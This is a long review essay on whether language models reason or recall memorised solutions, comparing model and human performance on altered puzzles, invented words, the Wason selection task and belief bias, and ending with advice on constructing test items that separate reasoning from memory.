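Telling models to avoid memorised solutions seems to help a little. In *PHANTOM RECALL*, Mukhopadhyay, Baral and colleagues (2025) wrote 149 variants of 25 classic puzzles. Their prompt banned outside knowledge and memorised solutions, and told models to read the problem twice, show every step and check the answer. Five small open models gained between 4.7 and 10.1 points. Qwen 2.5 7B, the highest scorer among them, rose from 49.7% to 56.4%. Because the prompt combined these instructions, we can't tell how much the ban on memorised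 solutions contributed.

Some of these variants would make a careful reader suspect a mistake too. In one, three ants on the corners of a triangle "randomly pick the clockwise direction". The intended answer is that they can't collide, because they all walk the same way. Models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic gave the original puzzle's answer, a three in four chance of a collision. In one model's explanation, the phrase was taken to mean "randomly pick a direction", which may well be what most people would assume the writer meant.

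None of these studies told a model which detail of a famous puzzle had changed. The newest models they tested were Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, and the riddle study ran those without thinking mode. So the results don't show how the models of late 2026 handle altered puzzles when they reason before answering.

| | Unfamiliar words | Famous puzzle with a small change |
|---|---|---|
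| Typical wrong answer | No single type. Examples include short guesses, actions the rules forbid and reasoning that stops a step early | The answer to the original puzzle, often with parts of its solution |
| Effect of renaming | Lowers accuracy in many models, but only slightly in some recent ones | Retelling the altered puzzle raised accuracy by 5 to 19 points in nine models from 2024 and 2025 |
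| Effect of more reasoning | Often large. It removed nearly all of the gap for family relations in four models tested in September 2026 | Almost none in two models that Yan and colleagues tested both ways in 2025. No direct evidence for models from 2026 |
| Response when told that the puzzle has changed | No direct evidence. In the nearest test, GPT-4 still failed most of the planning problems when it had a dictionary of the new names | No direct evidence for naming the change. A guarantee that the wording was correct added about 5 points on average in 2025 |

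## How people do when the content is unfamiliar

People reason better about some subjects than others, and psychologists have studied the difference since at least the 1920s. If people lose accuracy when a puzzle's wording changes, the same loss in a model isn't enough to show that it can't reason, unless we also conclude that people can't.

### Four cards and a rule

The best-known evidence comes from psychologist Peter Wason's selection task. Four cards show D, K, 3 and 7, and each has a letter on one side and a number on the other. The rule is that any card with a D on one side has a 3 on the other. Which cards do you need to turn over to find out whether the rule is true?

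The answer is D and 7. Only a card with a D and a number other than 3 would break the rule, and either of these could be one. The 3 can't break the rule whatever is behind it, because the rule allows other letters to have a 3 too. The K is irrelevant.

Wason and Shapiro (1971), in *Natural and contrived experience in a reasoning problem*, combined the results of four earlier experiments, which tested 128 students in total. Only five chose D and 7. Another 59 chose D and 3, and 42 chose D alone.

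Wason and Shapiro then gave the version with letters and numbers to 16 students and a more familiar rule to 16 others. The familiar rule was a claim by the experimenter, such as "Every time I go to Manchester I travel by car", and the cards showed Manchester, Leeds, car and train. Ten of the students given the familiar rule correctly chose Manchester and train, while two of those given letters and numbers chose the right cards.

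Everyday content doesn't always help this much. According to Psychology in Action's *Psychology Classics*, the psychologists Richard Griggs and James Cox failed to reproduce the result with Americans in 1982. Ragni, Kola and Johnson-Laird (2017), in *The Wason Selection Task*, pooled 228 experiments:

| Type of rule | Experiments | Correct choice |
|---|---|---|
| Abstract, such as letters and numbers | 104 | 19% |
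| Everyday, such as journeys | 44 | 29% |
| Deontic, about what people must or may do | 80 | 64% |

These percentages include only participants who made one of the four standard choices (D; D and 3; D, 3 and 7; D and 7), so the share of all participants who were right is lower.

A typical deontic rule is that anyone drinking beer must be over a certain age. Griggs and Cox asked people to imagine they were police officers looking for underage drinkers in a bar, and 75% chose correctly, according to Nautilus. But people in this version accept the rule and look for someone breaking it, whereas with letters and numbers they have to find out whether the rule is true. The 45-point difference between abstract and deontic rules is therefore not purely an effect of content. Everyday rules, which usually keep the original question, raised the share of correct answers by only 10 points.

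### Believable and unbelievable conclusions

A syllogism is an argument with two premises and a conclusion, and it is valid if the conclusion must be true whenever the premises are. For example, if nothing addictive is cheap and some cigarettes are cheap, it follows that some cigarettes are not addictive, which is hard to believe. It is easy to believe that some addictive things are not cigarettes, but this doesn't follow, because the premises allow every addictive thing to be a cigarette.

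In *On the conflict between logic and belief in syllogistic reasoning* (1983), Evans, Barston and Pollard used arguments like these to measure belief bias, the tendency to accept an argument because its conclusion is believable. The table shows how often students accepted each type of argument as valid.

| Argument | Experiment 1 (24 students) | Experiment 2 (64 students) | Experiment 3 (32 students) |
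|---|---|---|---|
| Valid, believable | 92% | 86% | 91% |
| Valid, unbelievable | 46% | 62% | 53% |
| Invalid, believable | 92% | 66% | 67% |
| Invalid, unbelievable | 8% | 13% | 6% |

In the first experiment, 92% of the students accepted believable conclusions, whether or not the conclusions followed from the passage. The third experiment put more stress on answering "yes" only if the conclusion followed, but the bias remained. *Individual differences in working memory capacity and resistance to belief bias* (Robison and Unsworth, 2016) found the same bias in 157 people, who were slower and less accurate when logic and belief conflicted.

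When the conclusion was unbelievable, the students accepted far more valid than invalid arguments, so they were not ignoring logic. Newstead, Pollard and colleagues describe two explanations for this pattern in *The source of belief bias effects in syllogistic reasoning*. People may check the logic only when they doubt the conclusion, or they may misunderstand what it means for a conclusion to follow necessarily.

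Belief bias in people resembles the trouble language models have when a puzzle uses familiar words but changes the usual rule, as in "an enemy's enemy is an enemy". It explains little about how people handle invented words, because they have no prior beliefs about a word like "blimming".

### The same tests for people and models

In *Language models, like humans, show content effects on reasoning tasks*, Lampinen, Dasgupta and colleagues (2024) gave people and models the same problems with three kinds of content. They wrote new problems because the classic ones appear in articles and course materials that models may have trained on.

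The easiest task was a one-step comparison. Given that puddles are bigger than seas, for example, the solver had to choose between "seas are bigger than puddles" and "seas are smaller than puddles". The other tasks were to judge syllogisms and to solve the selection task. In the comparisons and syllogisms, the content agreed with common beliefs, violated them or used invented words such as "kleegs" and "feps". In the selection task, the rules were realistic, arbitrary or written with invented words.

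The researchers recruited 625 people in Britain, each of whom answered one question from each task. Another 360 did only the selection task and were offered a 50p bonus for a correct answer, which made no significant difference. The five main models were Chinchilla, three versions of PaLM 2 and GPT-3.5, all from 2023 or earlier. In the main runs, the models wrote no intermediate steps. The researchers counted as a model's answer the option whose probability the question raised most or, for comparisons, the most probable option.

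| Task | People | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Comparisons | High accuracy, no significant content effect | The same |
| Syllogisms | More accurate when belief and logic agreed | The same in all five |
| Selection task | Near chance overall, but better with realistic rules | Generally more accurate than people, and better with realistic rules, though only marginally so in two models |

Invented words caused people and models almost no trouble in the comparisons. In the syllogisms, these words led both people and models to answer "valid" slightly too often. GPT-3.5 and Chinchilla answered "valid" for nearly every nonsense syllogism, whatever its logic, while the PaLM models' answers still depended on the logic.

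In the selection task, some models did better with invented words than with arbitrary rules. The comparison isn't exact, because the nonsense rules had a simpler form, such as "if the cards have more bem, then they have less stope", and matching cards to them was more direct. With the other rules, the solver may have to work out whether a card fits, for instance by noticing that "shoes" is plural.

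People who took longer on the selection task did better. The slowest 15%, who spent more than 80 seconds on it, beat chance on realistic rules but not on the others. Writing out a chain of thought helped a strong model reach fairly high accuracy even on arbitrary and nonsense rules. The models tended to be less confident about the comparisons and syllogisms that took people longer.

Lampinen and colleagues suggest two ways models could have come to resemble people. They may have copied human mistakes from their training text, or they may have learned to rely on content for the same reason people do, because most of what they encounter is familiar and believable.

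### Reasoning models on the same tasks

Reasoning models have since become much better at both classic tasks, but content still affects some of them. *Evaluation of Deontic Conditional Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Abe, Ozeki and colleagues, 2026) introduces 160 selection problems, half with deontic rules and half with arbitrary ones. The table gives the accuracy of six models from 2024 and 2025, tested without worked examples. The first four are reasoning models.

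| Model | Deontic rules | Arbitrary rules | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 100% | 70% | 30 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 67.5% | 40% | 27.5 |
| Qwen3-32B | 98.8% | 60% | 38.8 |
| Qwen3-14B | 97.5% | 52.5% | 45 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 77.5% | 38.8% | 38.7 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 62.5% | 52.5% | 10 |

The gaps resemble those in people, but the errors are often different. People usually leave out the card that could disprove the rule, which is the 7 in Wason's version. On arbitrary rules, gpt-oss-120b chose the equivalent card 95% of the time and always chose the other correct card, so most of its errors came from turning over extra cards. Some of these errors may come from reading "if" as "if and only if", which would make all four cards necessary.

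The best models of 2025 showed almost no belief bias on syllogisms. *Understanding Syllogistic Reasoning in LLMs from Formal and Natural Language Perspectives* (Poddar, Sahoo and Ghosh, 2025) tested 14 models on 40 syllogisms in four versions each, including versions with nonsense words like "blargs" and "zimons". Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 100% when logic and belief agreed and 98.6% when they conflicted. It gave the same answer on the normal and nonsense versions 98.8% of the time.

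Some weaker models had far larger gaps, up to 46.9 points for Llama 3.2 3B, but these gaps are poor evidence of belief bias. Poddar and colleagues labelled the nonsense conclusions "unbelievable", so most of the problems in the "agree" group are invalid and most in the "conflict" group are valid. From their totals, a model that rejected every argument would score 78% on the first group and 26% on the second, a gap of 52 points even if its beliefs played no part. Llama 3.2 3B came close, accepting only 16% of the valid arguments. Gemini 2.5 Pro's scores don't have this problem because it answered nearly every problem correctly.

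### How far the comparison with people goes

People also do worse when the content is unfamiliar, and nobody concludes that they can't reason. So a similar drop in a model's accuracy doesn't prove that the model is only matching patterns. It doesn't show that the model reasons either, because the drop could have a different cause in models than in people. If models copied human mistakes from their training text, for example, the resemblance would come from the text and wouldn't be evidence that they think the way people do.

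The argument also applies only to puzzles on which people lose accuracy too. People handled kleegs and feps about as well as seas and puddles, so a model that failed such easy comparisons only when the words were invented would be failing where people don't. The argument is stronger for harder puzzles, such as the respelled language problems, on which volunteers also scored lower.

People and models are hard to compare fairly. In the study by Lampinen and colleagues, people clicked on one card at a time, could change their minds, and had up to five minutes per question. The models had to give both cards at once. A model that must answer immediately has less chance to work the problem out, but one with a long chain of thought may have an advantage over a volunteer who wants to finish quickly.

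Models have also been trained on far more text about these tests than most volunteers have read. The selection task has been a textbook example for decades, and its format is recognizable even with new cards. Memory gives models an unfair advantage on such a test, but it can also lead them to wrong answers, as it did with riddles that most of the human participants had never seen.

Results also depend on who takes the test. Evans et al. (2015), in *Uncertain deduction*, argue that people usually need special training to reason from premises they have been told to assume, so errors by untrained people are no surprise. But trained people make errors too. Griggs and Ransdell (1986), in *Scientists and the Selection Task*, found that 20 scientists showed little understanding of how evidence could disprove the rule. Lampinen and colleagues cite a study in which mathematics students and academic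 mathematicians scored below 50% on an arbitrary version of the task.

### Having an ability and showing it

One objection to the argument is that human weakness is irrelevant, because the prompt states the rules and a system that can apply them should get the same answer whatever the names are. Fast Downward, the conventional planning program, does this. Lampinen and colleagues trace this view to the idea that reasoning works on symbols from which "all meaning had been purged". They suggest that reasoning in both people and models may instead be a matter of degree and sensitive to content.

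The reply is right about a system that only applies the rules. But a solver that can apply the rules may still use another method, or fail to start, when the content is unfamiliar.

In Wason and Shapiro's other experiment, 12 students turned over 24 cards one at a time and said whether each made a rule true, made it false or was irrelevant. Only 1.4% of their judgments departed from the expected pattern, though the researchers corrected some kinds of mistake. The students then saw four of the same cards and had to choose which to turn over to test the rule. Only two chose correctly. The others could recognise a card that broke the rule, but didn't use that knowledge to choose which cards to turn over.

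The same person can also succeed on one argument and fail on another. In the third experiment by Evans and colleagues, each student judged two valid arguments with unbelievable conclusions. Nine of the 16 students who accepted one argument also accepted the other, compared with eight of the 16 who rejected the first. If some students had the ability and others lacked it, the first group should have done much better. The sample is small, but the result suggests that most of the variation was within each person.

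This distinction could be used to excuse any failure, so a model should get credit for an ability it didn't show only if the same model succeeds in some other condition without being given the answer or the method. Qwen3.8-27B met this standard in Pashby's test of family relations, where it did as well with invented words as with familiar ones once it had room to reason. GPT-4 did not meet it on Mystery Blocksworld, where it failed most of the problems even with a dictionary. GPT-4 may have had the ability, but that experiment provides no evidence that it did.

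## Why unfamiliar words can cost accuracy

Researchers have proposed several reasons why a model that solves a puzzle in familiar words might fail it in invented ones. The invented words don't hint at which steps make sense, and they usually break into more tokens. The model also has to keep track of what each word stands for, and its training text contained few problems written this way. Renaming tends to introduce all of these difficulties at once, which makes their effects hard to separate. But the explanations lead to different predictions about which names should reduce accuracy the most.

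Świechowski, Żychowski and Mańdziuk (2026), in *Reasoning Capabilities of Large Language Models. Lessons Learned from General Game Playing*, tried three kinds of new names on the same 35 games, including chess, checkers and a version of Pac-Man. Each model received a game's rules in a formal logic language and the moves from the first five turns, then had to list every fact about the resulting position. The table shows how often the list was exactly right.

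| Model | Original names | Random strings | "term1", "term2" and so on | Dictionary words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 73.4% | 64.3% | 58.3% | 52.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 59.1% | 41.1% | 42.7% | 31.3% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 38.9% | 7.9% | 8.3% | 1.4% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 13.3% | 5.9% | 1.0% | 0.1% |

Of the three kinds of name, dictionary words hurt accuracy most for all four models. Missing hints alone don't explain this, because none of the three kinds gives a clue to the rules. Splitting names into tokens doesn't explain it either, because a random string of five to eight letters and digits usually breaks into several tokens, while a noun like "chair" is often just one. Świechowski and colleagues think the everyday meanings of the dictionary words conflicted with the rules. They also suggest that names like "term1" and "term2" are easy to confuse, but the evidence is mixed, since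 only Gemini 2.5 Pro and Llama did clearly better with random strings.

### Helpful and misleading words

A name like "capture" suggests what a rule does before the solver has worked through it. If such hints matter, accuracy should be higher with helpful names than with meaningless ones, and lowest with misleading names. The game scores fit both predictions.

Even a game's original names can mislead a model. In a trading game called Farmers, common sense suggests that a player who buys or grows one kind of goods should lose any other kind, but the written rules don't say so. The Gemini models applied this missing rule anyway and got the position wrong. But when asked whether the rules contained mistakes, Gemini 2.5 Pro pointed out the omission.

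Programming languages allow a cleaner test, because every symbol has an exact definition. In *LLMs Lean on Priors, Not Programming Language Semantics*, Thimmaiah, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave models the full rules of a language and asked them to work out the final values of the variables in 162 short programs. One version of the language replaced the operators and keywords with letters from the Caucasian Albanian script, which models rarely encounter. Another kept the familiar operators but swapped their meanings, so that + subtracted and < meant "greater than".

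| Model | Usual meanings | New symbols | Swapped meanings |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, reasoning step by step | 65% | 27% | 3% |
| QwQ-32B | 98% | 86% | 7% |
| o3-mini | 100% | 95% | 63% |
| GPT-5-mini | 100% | 99% | 79% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 99% | 100% | 98% |

New symbols only remove hints, while swapped symbols give wrong ones, which lowered accuracy far more in every model here except Gemini 2.5 Pro. The exact scores depend on how the prompt states the rules. With a second, less detailed set of rules, QwQ-32B scored 71% on the swapped programs.

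Misreading the rules can't explain much of this. In a separate check, most models matched the rules to plain English descriptions almost perfectly, even when the meanings were swapped. They understood that + now meant subtraction but still added. Step-by-step reasoning raised GPT-4o-mini's score from 24% to 65% with the usual meanings, but its score went from 6% to 3% with the swapped ones. This looks more like the trouble models have with altered famous puzzles than trouble with invented words.

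On longer programs, unfamiliar symbols again lowered accuracy, even for the strongest model. On machine-generated programs with a median length of 794 lines, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 69% with the usual meanings, 47% with new symbols and 39% with swapped ones.

### What nonsense words still give away

Replacing words removes less meaning than one might expect. In *The Astonishing Ability of Large Language Models to Parse Jabberwockified Language*, Lupyan and Yang (2026) took 150 passages from podcasts, screenplays and fiction and replaced the content words with nonsense. They kept words like "the" and "of" and endings like "-ed", then asked GPT-5.1 to translate the passages back into English.

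One example begins "In the Staught Splunk, sprarb phlaint has phlol over any bredge strith's phlaint". Given the full passage, a Gemini model correctly identified the subject as US federal law taking priority over state law.

GPT-5.1's translations scored 0.59 on average for similarity in meaning to the originals and 0.43 against random passages of the same genre, so they captured something specific to each text. The average similarity to the originals was just as high when the word BLANK replaced every content word, which also hid any repetition of words. Only reasoning models did the task well.

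Memory of the passages explains some of the best results, such as a nearly perfect reconstruction of part of *Great Expectations*. But the models also recovered much of the meaning of unpublished student essays. In nine matched pairs, texts from the training data scored 0.69 and unpublished ones 0.61, a difference that was not statistically reliable. People can also recover some meaning from nonsense words. In an earlier experiment, after reading a long children's story in nonsense words once, 38% of adults identified a "stronk", which stood for a cricket, as an insect, compared with none of those who hadn't read the story.

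This is a problem for tests that use invented words to exclude prior knowledge, because grammar gives a model one more clue for translating the puzzle back into familiar terms. For example, "Ana blims Bo" shows that blimming is something one person does to another. Grammar probably reveals less in a short puzzle than in these passages, which averaged 557 tokens, because the translations improved when the model had more text. But a puzzle also states its rules, which were enough for Gemini 3.1 Pro to recognise the renamed Sokoban.

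The guessed meaning can also be wrong in ways that matter for logic. In the passage about federal law, the model translated a discussion of labels on medical devices as one about labels on cigarettes. This hardly affects the gist, but the answer to a logic puzzle can depend on such a detail. So the ability to recover meaning may raise a model's score when the invented relation behaves like a familiar one, and lower it when the resemblance is only partial.

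### Breaking words into pieces

A model has a fixed vocabulary of tokens and splits any word outside it into pieces. *Broken Words, Broken Performance* (2025) gives the example of "Ostriches", which one model receives as "O", "str", "ich" and "es". The study describes a few cases in which replacing a split word with a synonym that doesn't split led to a better answer. But a synonym also changes the word itself, so the improvement may not come from avoiding the split.

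In *Broken Tokens?*, Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2025) gave models ordinary text and changed only how it was split into tokens, so that "cat" might arrive as "c" and "at". If splitting alone makes invented words hard, it should make familiar words hard too. The table shows the average share of its normal score that each model kept across 20 sets of questions.

| Model | Random splits | One character per token |
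|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 93.4% | 90.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 87.7% | 79.4% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 73.1% | 62.0% |

Splitting words therefore lowered accuracy, but the models that were better to begin with lost less, and all three are small by current standards. The comparison with invented words is imperfect, because a model can put "c" and "at" back together to get a word it knows, while the pieces of "blims" don't form one.

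Sometimes an unusual split even improves accuracy. Llama 3.1 8B normally receives long numbers in groups of three digits counted from the left. When Zheng and colleagues grouped the digits from the right, as commas do, its accuracy on sums with ten-digit numbers rose from 36.5% to 70.2%.

Other researchers consider splitting words into tokens a more serious obstacle. In *Tokenization Constraints in LLMs*, Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2025) argue that a model can fail even when it writes out its steps if its tokens merge or hide the basic units of a problem. They report that GPT-4o-mini could outperform the much larger o1 when the format kept those units separate. *Say Anything but This* (2026) describes a different fault. Models asked to replace certain words sometimes produced different tokens that spelled the same word, so the text didn't change.

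These problems matter most when the solver has to work with the individual letters or digits in a word or number, as in arithmetic. In a relation puzzle, the solver only has to recognise "blims" as the same word each time, and the tokenizer usually splits a word the same way if its capitalisation and the spacing around it don't change.

Unfamiliar symbols can also cause difficulty when they are barely split into smaller tokens, or not split at all. *Investigating the interaction of linguistic and mathematical reasoning in language models* (Bhattacharya, Papadimitriou and colleagues, 2025) adapted ten puzzles about number words, which often leave an operation unstated. The French for 29, for example, is *vingt-neuf*, literally "twenty-nine", with no word for "plus". In one setting, single letters stood for the number words, with spaces between them to keep the tokens separate. o1-mini solved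 practically all of the puzzles when they included familiar signs such as +, but an unfamiliar symbol such as α in the same position didn't reliably help.

Both + and α are single characters, so splitting can hardly explain the difference. But a solver already knows which operation + stands for, and has to work out the meaning of α. The experiment therefore measures the effect of missing information as well as unfamiliarity, and it involved only ten puzzles and two older models.

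Thimmaiah and colleagues report similar evidence from short programs. Their unfamiliar letters took up more tokens than ordinary operators, which lengthened the median program from 81 tokens to 142. Swapping the meanings of familiar operators left the length at 81 tokens but reduced accuracy far more in most models. Given these results and the poor results for dictionary words in the games, splitting words into more tokens is probably not the main cause, although it may add to the difficulty for weaker models.

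### Linking a name to its facts

To use "Ana blims Bo", a model has to connect Ana with Bo and keep that pair apart from all the others in the prompt. Researchers call this binding. Feng and Steinhardt (2023), in *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, studied it with prompts that place Alice in the French capital and Bob in the Thai one. The model then had to say which city Bob lives in. They propose that binding works like this:

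1. The model creates an internal tag for each pair. The tag doesn't depend on what the words mean.
2. It adds one tag to its representations of "Alice" and "France", and another to those of "Bob" and "Thailand".
3. When the question mentions Bob, it finds the country that has Bob's tag.

A model's internal representations are long lists of numbers, so researchers can change them and see how the answer changes. Feng and Steinhardt estimated the difference between the two tags from many examples, then used it to swap the tags on the two countries. LLaMA-30B's accuracy fell from at least 99% to at most 3%, as expected if it was now matching each person with the wrong country. Swapping the tags on the people as well restored accuracy to at least 97%. Random changes of the same size made almost no difference.

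The tags seem to be largely independent of the subject. With three pairs in the prompt, tags taken from a task about coloured shapes gave 71% accuracy on the question about cities, compared with 33% for guessing. A mechanism like this could work for an invented word, since it doesn't need the word to mean anything. But most of the names in the experiments were familiar and only one token long. Tags from a task whose answers were several tokens long gave 47%, which could mean that binding is less regular for split words, though that task also differed in other ways.

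Longer lists are harder for models. Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025), in *Mixing Mechanisms*, used prompts like "Pete loves jam, Ann loves pie", with up to 20 such pairs. To answer "Who loves pie?", a model can locate pie in the second pair and retrieve the person in that position. This method worked well near the start and end of a list, but in the middle the position signal was blurred across neighbouring pairs. The models compensated with two other methods, one that looks up the partner of the word in the question and one that follows a pointer straight to the answer.

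If invented words are hard because models must keep track of them, accuracy should drop slightly in a puzzle with two new words and more in one with dozens. The drop should also grow with the number of steps. In the game experiment, the gap between Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy with the original names and with names like "term1" grew from 9 points after one turn to 18 after ten.

Small errors accumulate whatever their cause, so the growing gap fits almost any explanation, including this one. If a model gets each step right 99% of the time with familiar names and 97% with new ones, the gap in how often it gets every step right is 2 points after one step and about 17 after ten. Gemini also lost 9 points on the first turn, when there was little to keep track of, so losing track over a long game can't be the only problem.

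Written steps should help the model keep track, because each step puts the latest result near the end of the text, where the model can use it without searching the whole prompt. This would explain why a few hundred tokens of reasoning almost eliminated the gap in Pashby's family puzzles, and why GPT-4o did so badly at depth 2 when it guessed.

### Applying a rule to arbitrary words

Besides binding words to each other, a solver must apply a rule whatever the words are. In *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025) looked for this ability inside Llama 3 70B. They gave the model patterns of randomly chosen tokens, such as "lamp tree lamp, fork cloud fork, stone bird", and asked for the next one. Here the answer is "stone", because the third word in each group repeats the first. The model was right 95% of the time.

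They traced the solution to three groups of attention heads, which are components that carry information from one token to another:

1. Early heads label the last word of each complete example by its role. In "lamp tree lamp", they mark the final "lamp" as a repeat of the first word.
2. Middle heads use the labels to predict the role that comes next, again a repeat of the first word.
3. Late heads find the word that fills this role in the unfinished example, which is "stone".

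To test this, Yang and colleagues compared prompts that contained examples like "lamp tree lamp" and "tree lamp lamp". Both end in "lamp", which repeats the first word in one and the second word in the other. When they copied the output of the early or middle heads from one prompt into the other, the model shifted towards the answer required by the pattern in the source prompt. The copied output therefore represented the word's role, not just the word. Disabling the most important heads quickly reduced the probability of the right answer to zero, while disabling less important heads did so only when almost none were left.

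This is strong evidence that a language model can follow a pattern in words it has no reason to associate with each other. However, the task is much simpler than the enemies puzzle. The model has to notice a repetition but doesn't have to read a stated rule or combine two relations.

The heads' output depends mainly on the role but still carries some information about which word fills it. Yang and colleagues suggest that this leftover information could explain content effects in models, and perhaps in people. If they are right, a word with strong associations could interfere with a rule even when the model has the right mechanism for applying it. That would fit the poor results for dictionary words and swapped operators, but nobody in these studies tested whether the leftover information causes the errors.

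### How common the problem is in training text

Models may also fail on invented words because of how they learn. *Embers of Autoregression* (R. Thomas McCoy and colleagues, 2024) argues that a system trained to predict text will do best on tasks and answers that are common in that text, even when a task has an exact rule that makes frequency irrelevant. In the enemies puzzle, the model should therefore make more mistakes when the answer is "torks" than when it is "friend", a more likely word, though the logic is the same.

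Some of the evidence suggests that models rely on what is common in their training text. When Lupyan and Yang asked models to translate each nonsense word, the models did better if the original was a common English word. The original word's frequency in English predicted success far more strongly than the number of times the nonsense word appeared in the passage. The results with swapped operators are also consistent with this explanation, because + almost always means addition in training text.

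But a word's rarity seems to matter less than how strongly its usual meaning suggests a different answer. In the games, all four models did better with random strings than with dictionary words, even though random strings are much rarer. The unfamiliar letters were rarer than any operator, but they reduced accuracy less than giving a familiar operator a new meaning did. A model can still do well despite a very strong association, as Gemini 2.5 Pro did when it scored 98% on the short programs with swapped meanings.

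### What small trained models can show

Some researchers study how training text shapes a model by training small networks on data they control. Li and Webb trained networks to complete patterns like A-B-A and A-B-B, and also tested whether a network represents the pattern separately from the tokens. They calculated the average difference between the network's internal activations on the two patterns and added it at the third token. If the network represents the pattern separately, its answer should switch to the one the other pattern requires.

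| Tokens in the vocabulary | Patterns in training | Answers that switched |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 2 | 0% |
| 100 | 2 | 5% |
| 500 or more | 2 | Nearly 100% |
| 100 | 10, all longer | 95% |

Li and Webb ran the test when each network had just reached 95% accuracy, so a network with 100 tokens and two patterns could solve new problems without a general representation of the pattern, apparently by relying on statistics about individual tokens. Networks learned the general solution sooner when their training data was more varied. Those with small vocabularies learned it too, but only after training had continued long past high accuracy.

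These results complicate the argument from frequency. A network can learn a method that works for invented words absent from its training data if the data contain the same structure in enough different words. Large language models train on extremely varied text, and the heads in Llama 3 70B resemble what Li and Webb found, though this doesn't prove that variety produced them.

The thresholds almost certainly don't carry over to large models. The main networks in the experiments had about 90 million parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), while Llama 3 70B has about 70 billion. The smaller networks also learned only one task, developed only the first of the three groups of heads, and applied the pattern in a different way. Li and Webb say it is unclear how this process unfolds in large models, which train on mixed data and go through further stages of training. The experiments are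 better evidence about what kind of training data favours general rules than about whether a given commercial model has learned them.

### Facts stored as geometry

Rocha and colleagues argue that some networks can't apply a rule to new things at all. Their main example is a type of system that stores facts about people as positions in space. Training gives each person a list of numbers, called a vector, and gives each relation a vector too, so that the sums come out roughly right:

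- Alice + parent ≈ Bob
- Bob + parent ≈ Charlie

Adding the vector for "parent" twice leads from Alice to Charlie, so if the vector for "grandparent" is about twice that vector, the system will correctly connect Alice and Charlie as grandparent and grandchild. It hasn't learned the general rule that a parent's parent is a grandparent. If a user introduces David, Eve and Frank, who were not in the training data, the system has no vectors for them and can't work out anything about their family.

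The argument is convincing for networks that learn a separate vector for each person or thing, and Rocha and colleagues limit it to those networks. They acknowledge that other networks can apply rules to new things, including one with an external memory that did so almost perfectly. Yet they also use the argument to explain why language models do worse when synthetic nouns replace familiar ones.

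A language model builds a representation of a word like Ana or "blims" from the vectors for its tokens and from the surrounding prompt, so it doesn't need a ready-made vector for the whole word. The tags that Feng and Steinhardt found are part of this process. The behaviour of recent models also contradicts the strong version of the claim. For example, o3-mini was almost perfect with made-up operators that the prompt defined.

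Rocha and colleagues argue more broadly that a method that only approximates a rule will make small errors, which accumulate when the solver applies it many times. A model that gets 99.9% of its steps right would complete 1,000 steps without a mistake only about 37% of the time. This is true for familiar words as well as invented ones, so it can't explain lower accuracy on invented words unless those words also make the individual steps less accurate.

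## How to build items that separate reasoning from memory

Renaming a puzzle creates several difficulties at once, and changing a rule often makes a puzzle harder as well as less familiar. To find out what lowers a model's accuracy, a test writer needs items that differ in one respect at a time. The four versions of the enemies puzzle differ in this way, but few published tests include all four. For example, the planning experiments replaced words but never changed a rule, while the riddle study removed the trick from each riddle and kept the familiar wording.

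### Choosing the rules

The enemies puzzle is easy to explain but makes a poor test, because two relations allow very few new rules. A complete set of rules assigns either "friend" or "enemy" to each of four pairs (friend and friend, friend and enemy, enemy and friend, enemy and enemy), so there are 16 possible sets.

Half of the possible rule sets for combining "friend" and "enemy" contradict themselves. Suppose a friend's friend is an enemy and the other three rules are the usual ones. Ana is Bo's friend, Bo is Cy's friend, and Cy is Dee's enemy. A solver who starts with Ana and Bo finds that Ana is Cy's enemy, and therefore Dee's friend. A solver who starts with Cy and Dee finds that Bo is Dee's enemy, and therefore that Ana is Dee's enemy.

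Four of the eight consistent sets ignore at least one of the two relations in each pair. In two more, one relation always overrides the other, so a single enemy anywhere in the chain makes the answer "enemy", or a single friend makes it "friend". The remaining two are the usual rules and the usual rules with "friend" and "enemy" swapped, which are the same puzzle when the words are invented.

A relation can't take over if every relation appears exactly once in each row and column of the table of results. Four is the smallest number of relations for which such tables can be consistent and still have two different structures. One familiar example with four relations is the direction people face. Ana may face the same way as Bo, the opposite way, or a quarter turn clockwise or anticlockwise from him. The changed rules below alter only what happens when two quarter turns meet:

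| Relations to combine (in either order) | Usual rules | Changed rules |
|---|---|---|
| clockwise, clockwise | opposite | same |
| anticlockwise, anticlockwise | opposite | same |
| clockwise, anticlockwise | same | opposite |
| opposite, clockwise | anticlockwise | anticlockwise |
| opposite, anticlockwise | clockwise | clockwise |
| opposite, opposite | same | same |
| same, any relation | that relation | that relation |

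The usual rules follow from geometry. The changed rules can't hold for real directions, but they are consistent with each other. Renaming the relations can't turn one set into the other, because any relation combined with itself gives "same" under the changed rules, while two clockwise turns don't give "same" under the usual rules.

Even the changed rules describe something familiar, as small, tidy rule systems nearly always do. If each person has two light switches, two people's settings may match, differ only in the first switch, differ only in the second, or differ in both, and these relations combine exactly as in the last column.

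A random table is safer. There are 576 four-by-four tables in which each relation appears once in every row and column, and 161,280 five-by-five ones. With most of these tables, the answer can depend on which end of the chain the solver starts from (only 16 of the 576 are exceptions), so the prompt has to specify where to start. Rao and colleagues avoided the problem in their operator test by putting brackets in every chain.

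### Generating the problems

A short program can now produce chains of facts. It should leave "same" out of the facts, since that step takes no work. It should also keep only chains for which the two sets of rules give different answers, because otherwise a model that ignored the changed rules could still answer correctly.

With four facts, 56 of the 81 possible chains pass. Five facts add 120 passing chains and six add 284, so a large test needs several lengths. The writer should pick equal numbers of chains for each of the four answers. The operator test showed that random selection is risky with other rules, because long chains of AND are almost always False.

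A separate solver should check every item by combining its facts in every permitted order, and reject any item that gives more than one result. Cohn and Blackwell took most of the answers for QSTRBench from tables in existing spatial reasoning software rather than working them out by hand. For DERELAB, the test about rules with exceptions, Sadhu and colleagues generated a network of rules and then the sentences. A program recomputes the answer after each new fact. If two pieces of evidence conflict and neither is more specific, the answer is "unknown".

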